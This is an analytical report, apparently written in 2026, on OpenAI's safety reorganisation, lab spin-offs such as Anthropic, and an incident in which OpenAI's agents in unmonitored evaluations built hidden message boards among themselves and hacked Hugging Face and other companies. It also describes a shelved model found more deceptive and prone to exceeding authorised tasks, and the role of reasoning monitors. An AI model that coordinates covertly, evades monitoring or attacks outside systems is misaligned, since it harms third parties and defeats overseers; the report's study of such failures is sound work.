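OpenAI has not published a date for the reorganisation. Zeff wrote that Heidecke's departure "follows a reorganization" and quoted a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, without saying when Chen had sent it. Chen told staff in the memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under Glaese. The Next Web places the reorganisation before Heidecke's exit in one sentence and after it in another. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) places it before. Both were relaying Zeff's article, so they add no independent evidence.

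The merger most likely dates from early July. Zeff's use of "now" suggests the change was just taking effect, and OpenAI needed an interim head only because Heidecke was leaving, which he told staff in the week of 6 July. According to the article's subheading, OpenAI was trying to "further integrate" the teams, so the merger was probably still under way and some integration had probably happened earlier.

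The May sighting and the June alert therefore almost certainly came before the merger, and the response of 5 July came either before it or within days of it. Staff may have known for weeks that a reorganisation was coming, and people who expect a new boss can lose interest in problems that someone else will soon be responsible for. Nobody has reported that this happened at OpenAI. The merger could more easily have affected the period from 8 to 19 July, when the agents were attacking other companies and nobody at OpenAI had noticed.

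### Four missed warnings

Two employees emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report based partly on those emails, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no new protections.

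When its agents breached Hugging Face, OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI later estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company says it deliberately used weaker safeguards in these evaluations to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason for not blocking the agents' actions, but it does little to justify leaving them unmonitored.

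The second warning was the sighting in late May. OpenAI hasn't said which team saw the agents' messages or whom it told.

The alert of 27 June reached people who could stop the evaluation. They traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided to let the evaluation continue.

On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day security staff opened an incident. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the agents' messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of this response did not know the message board existed. Other staff had traced an alert to it only eight days earlier, so either nobody passed on the June finding or its importance was not understood.

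By 8 July the agents had built another message board. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, nearly eight weeks after the first sighting.

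OpenAI partly blames "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs". A failure to escalate problems to someone with more authority describes May and July fairly well. But the emails had already reached the top of the company, and the June alert reached staff who could have stopped the evaluation. In those cases, the people who received the information made the wrong decision.

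OpenAI's wording also varied, as the commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* noted. OpenAI wrote in its shorter account that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote only that some "could have". "Should have" is a stronger admission of fault, and by then Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the incident.

### Did turbulence cause the missed warnings?

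The July merger can't have caused the failures in May and June unless it began much earlier than the evidence suggests. The April reshuffle, which put Greg Brockman in charge of product strategy, is a more plausible cause. Employees told The New York Times that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, according to a Chinese summary, 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. If so, Brockman already had heavy responsibility for security when he took on another very large job about two months before the first sighting. The new job also gave him more reason to want models released on time.

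However, nobody has reported that Brockman saw the May or June warnings, or that his workload delayed a decision. The employees may also have sent their emails before April. Turbulence could plausibly have done harm in this way, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The earlier break-up of the mission alignment team probably mattered less, because watching agents during evaluations was never its task. If the team had still existed, some of its members might have heard about the messages and objected, but that is a guess.

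Other labs' experience suggests that this kind of failure can happen without an upheaval. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and 杨 adds Google to the list. Anthropic had far less public turmoil in its leadership than OpenAI in those months. If turbulence were the main cause, OpenAI should have been the only one of these labs to have such a failure.

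OpenAI had more such incidents than any other company, over a dozen, and experts found some of them especially troubling. Organisational turbulence might explain part of the difference, but so might a larger number of agents, worse training or a more thorough search for incidents after July.

The strongest argument that turbulence contributed to the incident rests on events in mid-July. According to Axios, WIRED reported that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" at around the time the escapes came to light. Heidecke had just told staff he was leaving, and Jain was taking over. A stable team might have paid more attention to the evaluations or reacted faster when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But the missing monitors were the bigger problem, and OpenAI had left them off before these staff changes.

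### Or did the incident cause the turbulence?

OpenAI's discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face could not have prompted the first departures. Heidecke, Achiam and Simo told staff about their plans at least ten days before the discovery. Simo was also ill.

Trouble that only some insiders knew about could still have contributed to Heidecke's departure. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the week that his departure became known, and said that the model showed more worrying misbehaviour than earlier models, according to Zeff. A head of safety might well resign over that. But OpenAI's leaders had not understood the agents' messages, so it would be surprising if Heidecke had left because of them, and he has not publicly given any such reason.

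From late July onwards, the incident explains much more. It led directly to the training pause and to new rules on monitoring. In August, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one person cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. This large, sudden restructuring increased safety capacity.

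The incident also contributed to the autumn departures. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in early October and cited the Hugging Face attack in an essay in *The Atlantic*, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson thinks OpenAI's method of releasing models and fixing what goes wrong guarantees failures, which grow as the models become more capable. He wants AI companies to meet standards like those of the nuclear industry, according to 94.5 WPTI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI had used this method for years, so the incident was probably an example of what worried him rather than his only reason for leaving.

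### Competition as a common cause

Competition could have caused both the missed warnings and the upheaval. The best evidence is Chen's memo explaining why OpenAI needed to merge the teams, because he wrote it before the company knew about the attack and had no need to explain the attack away. "We are training models at a much faster cadence," he wrote, "and release cycles have come down greatly in turn." He added that the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS. Poor coordination also kept the May sighting from reaching the people responding on 5 July, so the faster pace could plausibly have led to both.

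Some employees pointed to competition with rivals, which Chen did not mention in the quoted passages. According to AsiaOne, five people told Reuters that these employees had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that some concluded management cared more about keeping up with companies such as Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that competition was so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and was acting on the risks it found.

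The executives' answer to the two employees is even more direct evidence. Given the choice, the executives kept to the schedule rather than add more protection.

OpenAI's schedule may also have been tight for financial reasons. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its executives had revenue targets to meet whether or not Anthropic released anything that month. The long history of complaints also suggests a gradual decline, or a young company that had never built strong security. According to 杨, Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of a security firm, told The New York Times that OpenAI had grown enormously in four years and cared more about beating rivals than about strengthening its infrastructure. He blames both growth and competition, which are as hard to separate here as at other young labs.

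Competition also explains the break-in better than it explains the upheaval. Several competing labs had agents escape, which would be expected if competition made them all careless. But not all of them merged their safety teams or lost a head of safety, so something particular to OpenAI must also have contributed to the upheaval there.

### Could it have been a coincidence?

OpenAI changes so often that any incident there would probably fall close to a reorganisation. In mid-August, Axios listed the departures of four safety and ethics leaders: Achiam, Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. If they had left on random days between 1 January and 15 August, there would be about a 24% chance of at least two leaving in the 54 days between 26 May, roughly when a team first saw the messages, and 19 July. Chance alone could therefore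 explain such an overlap.

All four left after the end of June, which would happen only about 0.2% of the time if departure dates were random. This figure overstates how unlikely the timing was, because a list of recent exits leaves out people who left in January. The departures probably still had a shared cause, and the merger and the preparations for the share sale are both more likely explanations than an attack that OpenAI had not yet discovered.

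An anonymous source told Axios that people saw the wider run of executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. If that applied to the safety leaders too, the changes might have strengthened the company. But the source was talking about executives generally, and nobody has published evidence that Heidecke or the others did their jobs badly.

Pressure to release models quickly most likely helped bring about the merger and, together with old weaknesses in security, left the evaluations without proper monitoring. The incident then probably caused many of the changes in August and some of the conflict in the autumn. The upheaval of early summer may have slowed OpenAI's reaction in July, but the evidence that it caused the earlier failures is weak.

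### The Preparedness dispute

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web covered the denial.

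Both sides describe senior staff with separate responsibility for each kind of risk, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, was in charge for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI. When an earlier head was in charge, an OpenAI spokesperson had already described preparedness work as spread across several teams, so the change in July may have been smaller than "disbanded" implies.

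The more important question is who decides that a model is too dangerous to release. A named team used to be responsible for that judgement, and regulators or staff could hold it to account afterwards. OpenAI has said the research leaders report to Jain, but it has not explained whether she can stop a release if Glaese and Chen disagree.

### Should risk work sit in one team?

Chen told Zeff that safety staff should be integrated so that they have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A separate team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished. By then, changing its training would be slow and expensive, and a request for delay looks like an obstacle. According to The Next Web, many security organisations have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

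A central team can see a whole problem when separate groups each see only part of it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. One group saw the agents' messages in May, another traced an alert to them in June, and a third dealt with the damage in July without knowing about either discovery. A central team that received all three reports would have had a much better chance of seeing the pattern.

Yet a central team could just as easily have missed it. People working close to the models saw it first, and a distant team might never have heard about it. The on-call staff in June knew about the message board and still let the evaluation continue. An alignment researcher working with them might have explained why agents secretly helping each other is a more serious problem than an ordinary security fault.

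The merger under Glaese also creates a conflict of interest, which moving specialists around would not do by itself, because one executive now answers for both research progress and safety. She can settle disputes between the two quickly, without taking them to the chief executive. But if she favours speed, the safety staff no longer have an independent boss who might argue their case higher up.

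So it would make sense to put specialists inside the teams that build models and to keep a small central group that receives every serious warning and can stop an evaluation. OpenAI's changes go some way towards this. It promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A rule like that might have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, however OpenAI's teams were organised.

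### The October dismissals

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all worked on ways of keeping advanced AI under control. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, during its independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Balesni was also involved in the investigation. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

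According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A company does need rules about what employees share with outsiders, because an employee who sincerely wants to help an outside evaluator may still reveal security weaknesses or another team's secrets.

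Korbak, Balesni and Wang deny doing anything outside their jobs. Korbak says that he followed the policies in place at the time, while OpenAI was still writing the rules for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by monitors. He says that board members and top executives knew about this work, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says that she later asked for her access to be removed, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes.

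If Wang's account is complete, dismissal looks very harsh. Korbak's and Balesni's cases are harder to judge because they depend on what each of them shared and what their managers had approved. OpenAI has not published its evidence. The three also deny giving The Information material for an article about new designs that would make AI reasoning harder to monitor, and point out that the article undermined their own work. That argument is reasonable, but someone alarmed by such designs might have wanted the public to know about them.

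The incident only partly explains these dismissals. The attack led to the METR investigation that Korbak helped with, but Balesni's cross-company work had a different purpose, and Wang's trouble with the email account was unrelated to Hugging Face.

Better security may also have contributed to the conflict. AsiaOne reports that employees had complained for years that too many people at OpenAI could see sensitive work. In August the company was spending heavily to fix its security. A company that tightens its rules is likely to start punishing conduct it used to allow. That would fit both the three researchers' complaint that conduct "considered normal last month" had become grounds for dismissal and OpenAI's claim that it was enforcing a policy on information. Managers could have avoided much of the trouble by announcing the new limits first.

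In the letter, Korbak et al. are mainly concerned about the effect on colleagues. They write that communications about the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal until then. Such fear could arise even if the dismissals were justified, and it could end useful conversations with evaluators.

It is harder to say how strong the effect has been. The three were no longer at the company when they heard about their colleagues' fear, and people who have just lost their jobs are likely to hear most from those who sympathise with them. Petition signatures offer a rough measure. Before the dismissals, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. If only a few dozen signed a similar petition now, fear would be a likely reason, though not the only possible one.

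The three researchers also worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors.

### Signs of restraint and signs of loss

OpenAI took several expensive steps that summer and autumn to make its work safer. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of a model's written reasoning in training and evaluations whenever the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. By early September the company was publicly asking for the AI race to slow down, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

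In September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes Jain as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. This is the best evidence that the merger did not leave safety staff powerless, because they still ran tests that could produce unwelcome results, and the company acted on one at a commercial cost.

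The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved. A deceptive agent is also a bad product, so commercial executives and safety staff may have wanted the same thing. Attorneys general and newspapers were also watching the company closely at the time. OpenAI would face a harder test with a popular, obedient model that was good at helping people build weapons.

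The losses are more visible, but it is harder to judge how much they matter. In about three months, OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its chief futurist, its head of ethics, a former leader of its safety teams, the main author of its launch safety reports and three researchers, two of whom had helped investigate its worst incident. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

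Bot Mutiny quotes Robinson as writing that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". Much of that must be due to rapid hiring, but with so few long-serving employees, each experienced person who leaves is a greater loss.

OpenAI can hire and train new staff to run its monitors, and its written rules for pausing a run will still apply under new managers. It will take longer to replace people who have seen several generations of models fail, and to persuade their successors that it is safe to object. If attention to safety fades at OpenAI as it did at the drug companies, objecting to a release will probably also get harder as time passes after the attack.

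## When dissenters leave to found a rival lab

When dissenters leave to found a rival lab, every existing lab gains a competitor whose founders already know how their old employer builds its models. The split can therefore affect safety at the old lab, at the new one and at every lab that competes with them. If ten safety researchers instead take jobs at an existing lab, their old lab gets weaker and their new one gets stronger, but the number of labs stays the same.

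### How Anthropic began

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. His sister Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, has said that seven people left at first and others soon followed, as McDowell (2026) reports. Fletcher and Khan name eight early members, including Jared Kaplan, who had worked out "scaling laws" that predict how much a model improves as it grows, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time. Chris Olah, who studied the inner workings of models, and Jack Clark, who led policy, also left. Many of the people OpenAI lost both knew how to build powerful models and worried about them.

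The public explanation for the departures has changed over the years. In its announcement, OpenAI (2020) wrote that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In 2024 Dario Amodei denied on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*) that he had left because he disliked selling AI or because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3, and he said the disagreement was about how to develop AI cautiously and honestly. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure* reports that he later attributed the break to a loss of trust in the leaders' sincerity. In June 2026 he again cited a different vision and a lack of trust, according to Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026).

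A Wall Street Journal account republished by To Vima also describes years of quarrels about power and credit. Dario Amodei felt that Altman played down his contributions. He and his sister kept Greg Brockman off the language-model project, and Altman later accused the siblings of plotting against him. When Altman asked Amodei to stay in late 2020, he replied that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

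Amodei's actions before the split are the best evidence of how much safety mattered to him, because Anthropic did not yet have a reputation to protect. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker report that Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands while OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft in 2019. His top demand was to keep the "merge and assist" clause, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to AGI and to help it instead. Altman agreed, but Amodei then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which sell products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

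The concern about safety was real, but the personal quarrels were relevant too. Amodei wrote in private notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to Tech Brew. Someone who believes that about a chief executive will naturally want to report to the board instead, and to outsiders this looks just like a grab for power.

These accounts hardly mention rivalry with other labs, but they do mention the need for money, because the Microsoft deal weakened the promise Amodei cared about most.

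OpenAI reorganised as soon as Dario Amodei left. Mira Murati, who had led the launch of its first commercial product, took charge of research, product and partnerships, and Sam Altman called safety "a key part" of her new role. OpenAI was therefore tying safety more closely to its products just as some of its strongest internal critics were leaving. Anthropic's founders set up their lab as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance profit against a stated mission, and created a trust to help oversee its leaders.

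### A lab with nothing to sell

In a smaller split, Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with the investor Daniel Gross and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy. The company aims to build a safe superintelligence before it sells anything. The founders hoped this plan would free them from commercial pressure.

Safe Superintelligence still had to compete for staff. Gross, one of its three founders, left in mid-2025, about a year after it was founded, and joined Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and still held the post in 2026, according to StationLM's *Sam Altman's Big Little Lies*.

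A lab without products puts less pressure on its rivals to hurry, but it also has less influence over them because customers can't compare its models with theirs. Safe Superintelligence is therefore a poor test of the idea that a careful lab can improve the whole industry by example. Some splits also partly reverse, as when three founders of Thinking Machines returned to OpenAI together in January 2026.

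### Why disagreements produce new companies

Economists call a company a spin-off when its founders used to work for another firm in the same industry. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects the histories of leading spin-offs in cars, semiconductors and lasers. Many of the founders were senior people who had failed to persuade their bosses of an idea. Money mattered to them, but their main motive seems to have been to pursue something they believed in.

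The standard example dates from 1957, when eight top employees of Shockley Semiconductor left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. They disagreed with William Shockley about silicon transistors and about how he managed the company. A defence contractor on Long Island funded the new firm and later used its right to buy it. Fairchild co-invented the integrated circuit and led the industry alongside Texas Instruments. Its own employees then left to found 24 spin-offs, including Intel and AMD. Two groups left because Gordon Moore, one of the original eight and by then head of research, did not see the full potential of integrated circuits, which shows that people who leave because their boss won't listen can later fail to listen to their own staff.

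Klepper and Thompson turn such stories into a simple model. A company must choose a strategy without knowing which one is best. Each manager *i* has an estimate of the best strategy, *θᵢ*, and the company follows *x*, an average of these estimates weighted by each manager's influence. A manager who disagrees believes the company is losing (*θᵢ* − *x*)² in value, and leaves when this perceived loss is at least *k*, the cost of starting a new company.

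Suppose the strategy is the number of weeks a lab spends testing each model. Four managers want two weeks and a fifth wants 12. If all five have equal influence, the lab tests for four weeks. That is eight weeks less than the fifth manager wants, so her loss is 64. If *k* is 50, she leaves. If she had half of all the influence, the lab would test for seven weeks, her loss would be 25, and she would stay.

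Managers who shared their estimates and judged each other's evidence correctly would soon agree. To explain why disagreement lasts, Klepper and Thompson assume that one manager is better informed than her colleagues, who can't tell that she is and so give her view too little weight.

In this model, a split becomes more likely when the dissenter loses influence or when founding a company becomes cheaper. A new chief executive can easily reduce a dissenter's influence. Studies of semiconductor firms found more spin-offs after a firm hired a chief executive from outside, and a Danish study found more after any recent change of chief executive. A change of chief executive at an AI lab might therefore cause a second shock, a split. Competition between investors to fund AI labs should also make splits more likely because it makes founding a lab cheaper.

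Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spin-off founders left to continue with an old idea that their employer was abandoning. Anthropic partly fits this pattern, because its founders planned to do more research and less product development just as OpenAI was starting to sell its models.

### Why AI labs are different from chip makers

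Klepper and Thompson suspect that spin-offs are good for society. Managers often misjudge new ideas, and a spin-off gives a rejected idea a second chance. If the idea works, other companies can copy it, including the one that rejected it.

Klepper and Thompson's model offers less support for splits at AI labs than it seems to. It leaves out imitation, so their claim of a social benefit is an informed guess rather than a result. It also assumes that the dissenter is better informed, so it can't show that real dissenters are right. To keep the mathematics manageable, they leave out competition between a spin-off and its parent, which is the main worry for AI labs.

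Chip makers also learned fairly quickly from their sales whether an idea was good. Anthropic's sales show that it makes useful models, but they are very little evidence of whether its methods would control a much more powerful one. When a chip start-up failed, its investors and staff bore most of the loss, whereas a dangerous AI model could harm people who have never dealt with the lab that built it.

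If three labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Adding a more careful fourth lab, with a 1% chance, raises the total to 1 − (0.98³ × 0.99), or about 6.8%. To bring it back to 5.9%, the other three would each have to cut their risk by about a sixth. So even a very careful new lab adds to the danger unless it makes its rivals safer or replaces some of their riskier work.

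### How a split could help

The most direct benefit is that cautious people gain control of a lab. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had to ask Altman to keep a safety promise, while at Anthropic he can make such decisions himself, subject to the board. In 2026 Anthropic chose not to give all its customers a new class of model, Mythos, because of what it could do in cyberwarfare. Daniela Amodei said customers wanted the model but others needed more time to patch security flaws.

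That decision is evidence of restraint, though OpenAI also shelved a model in 2026, so a lab doesn't need cautious founders to hold one back. Daniela Amodei also said that until recently safety and revenue rarely conflicted, because businesses want reliable models. If she is right, Anthropic's behaviour in its early years is weak evidence of which its leaders would choose if the two did conflict.

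Dario Amodei defends the split by arguing that rivals will copy a careful lab if it succeeds. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it changes other companies' behaviour far more than arguing with a boss does. He doesn't mind who wins, as long as they all copy one another's good practices.

The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it reached a level without those safeguards. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* dates OpenAI's Preparedness team, which had a similar purpose, to December 2023. Such frameworks then became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to GovAI.

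The order of events is consistent with OpenAI having copied Anthropic but doesn't prove that it did. The British government held a summit on AI safety in November 2023, so labs had other reasons to show that they had a plan. The influence on laws is more impressive, because lawmakers could build on policies that companies were already using, and a law still applies even if the company that invented the practice drops it.

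A lab can also learn from the one its founders left. OpenAI's "model spec", which describes how its models should behave, resembles the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its own models. Dario Amodei considered this part of the race to the top, and said the spec contained ideas Anthropic could adopt in turn.

A split might also force the old lab to compete for safety researchers. If researchers can easily move to a lab that takes their work more seriously, their employer has to treat them better or lose them. Jan Leike joined Anthropic after resigning from OpenAI in 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led the development of a method for training models on human feedback, also moved to Anthropic that August, but left for Thinking Machines within about six months. OpenAI has occasionally hired from Anthropic too, including Dylan Scandinaro to lead Preparedness.

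Fletcher and Khan mapped the careers of about 60 leading people across around 40 organisations. They found that those interested in safety tended to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new companies, while more commercially minded people stayed or came back. The map covers only leaders, so it may miss what happens among ordinary researchers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, Altman explained the departures by saying that his "vibes" did not suit much of traditional AI safety work. That doesn't suggest he was fighting to prevent them. Anthropic has given unhappy safety researchers somewhere to continue their work, but there is little sign that this made OpenAI try much harder to keep them.

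### How a split could do harm

The obvious drawback of founding a rival lab is that it adds a competitor. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, which put it ahead of OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Fletcher and Khan argue that Anthropic's success accelerated a product race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate. Its growing number of business customers was one reason for OpenAI's "code red" in 2025.

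The founders reply that powerful AI will arrive whatever they do, so careful labs should be among those building the best models. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, calls this the first half of their thesis and the race to the top the second. The reply is reasonable as far as it goes, because Google, Meta and xAI would be racing anyway. But even if powerful AI is inevitable, an extra strong competitor probably makes it arrive sooner. The split also added less variety than a chip spin-off might have, because both labs went on to build ever larger models using the work on scaling that Kaplan had done at OpenAI.

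The old lab also loses its critics. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, some of the people with the most reason to support it had been at Anthropic for almost three years. Their seniority might have mattered more than their numbers. A dozen more refusals to sign the letter demanding Altman's return would have lowered the share of employees who signed only from 97% to about 96%. But the board needed a credible successor, and The Information reported that it approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman as part of merger talks with Anthropic. If Amodei had stayed at OpenAI, the directors might have had an internal candidate whom the researchers already knew. He might equally have lost his influence long before then.

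OpenAI rebuilt some of what it had lost by creating the Superalignment team, though the exodus of 2024 undid much of that work. A lab can recover from a split, but only if someone there wants to replace the people who left.

The most serious objection is that the new lab will face the same pressure as the old one. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the original's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

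In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for easing its safety restrictions. An executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

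The argument for continuing may well be correct, since a lab that stops while its rivals continue could lose its influence and gain the world little time. But every lab can make that argument, including the lab that Anthropic's founders left because they didn't trust its leaders to be careful. The founders also knew they had competitors when they made the promise in 2023, but by 2026 it had become harder to keep.

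The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removes a promise, though its table of contents also lists a safety roadmap, risk reports, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the dangers of Anthropic's models than before. But a report on a danger helps only if somebody acts on it, and in the old policy Anthropic at least stated in advance what it would do.

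The change also weakens the case for a race to the top. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi describes outsiders who believe Anthropic broke its commitments and ask why any other lab should now make similar ones. If rivals copied the original policy, they may also copy the decision to weaken it.

Jacob Coxon left the industry altogether when he resigned from Anthropic, rather than look for a more careful lab, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*.

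On this evidence, a split can give cautious people authority and a chance to invent better rules, but it can't protect those rules from competitive pressure. The laws that grew out of safety frameworks are more likely to last, because they apply to several rivals at once. So far, these laws have done more to spread written safety plans than to revive the promise to stop.

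## Does turbulence early in a lab's life help or harm?

People disagree about whether early turbulence makes a lab more dangerous later or makes it more careful. Anthropic's founders hoped that a lab that started with careful habits would keep them. OpenAI had a rougher start. One of its founders demanded control and left when the others refused, and a year later the non-profit added a for-profit company.

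### Two claims about early shocks

One view is that an organisational shock in a lab's first few years helps by lowering the total harm we should expect from the lab over its life. While its models are weak, a few months of confusion can't hurt many people. A fight over who is in charge also reveals gaps in the lab's rules while those gaps are still easy to fix, and the people who lived through it may form habits that protect the lab once its models are powerful.

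One argument is that an early shock raises the expected harm. The people who lose an early fight may be the most cautious founders. Those who stay may learn to distrust each other and treat every disagreement as a crisis. The winners then hire people who share their priorities, and the lab may keep those priorities permanently.

People who argue about this often confuse whether an early shock is better than a late one with whether it is better than none. Chickenpox is usually milder in children than in adults, so catching it early is better than catching it late, but never catching it is better still. Similarly, an early shock might do less damage than a late one and still do more harm than good. Early turbulence helps only if it prevents or softens some later trouble.

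"Early" can mean that a lab is young or that its models can do very little. Both were true of OpenAI when it had its first shocks. xAI was also young when it lost the last of Musk's eleven co-founders in March 2026, but it was already running a powerful chatbot with many users. The argument that early confusion does little harm therefore applies much better to OpenAI in 2018 than to any lab that starts today.

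### Imprinting

Imprinting is the lasting mark that founding conditions leave on an organisation. The idea comes from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued in 1965 that organisations keep features from their founding long after the original reasons for them have gone. Founders choose the first staff and rules. Those staff hire people who fit in, and managers build later rules on the early ones, so the founders' choices become harder to change every year.

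Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) report in *Labor Pains* that, in their earlier work on Silicon Valley start-ups, a founder's original ideas about how to run the company predicted how heavily managed it was years later, while the current chief executive's ideas did not. This makes it less likely that founders had adjusted their memories to fit the present. If they had, the current chief executive's ideas should have predicted how heavily managed the company was at least as well as the founder's did.

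Founders can also affect how much risk a company takes. The business school IESE describes research by Almandoz on local banks, which have to make profits and serve their communities. The founders' backgrounds predicted how risky a bank became, but much less strongly when the founding group was small. AI labs also try to serve two purposes, but most began with just a few founders, which is a reason not to read too much into any one founder's views.

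Imprinting supports both claims equally well, because a lab can keep bad habits as easily as good ones.

### Back to the fragility of youth

Stinchcombe also observed that new organisations fail more often than old ones. Their staff are still learning their jobs and hardly know each other, and customers have little reason to trust them. In 1984 Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that a deep restructuring returns an older organisation to this fragile state. People have to learn new roles and build new working relationships, so the organisation loses much of the reliability it had gained with age.

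The theory applies only to changes in an organisation's core features, which *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) lists as mission, form of authority, main technology and marketing strategy. The paper repeats the original example of a university, which changes its textbooks all the time but would find it extraordinarily hard to switch from the liberal arts to vocational training. At an AI lab, a change in who controls the lab would affect the core, but a new team structure might not.

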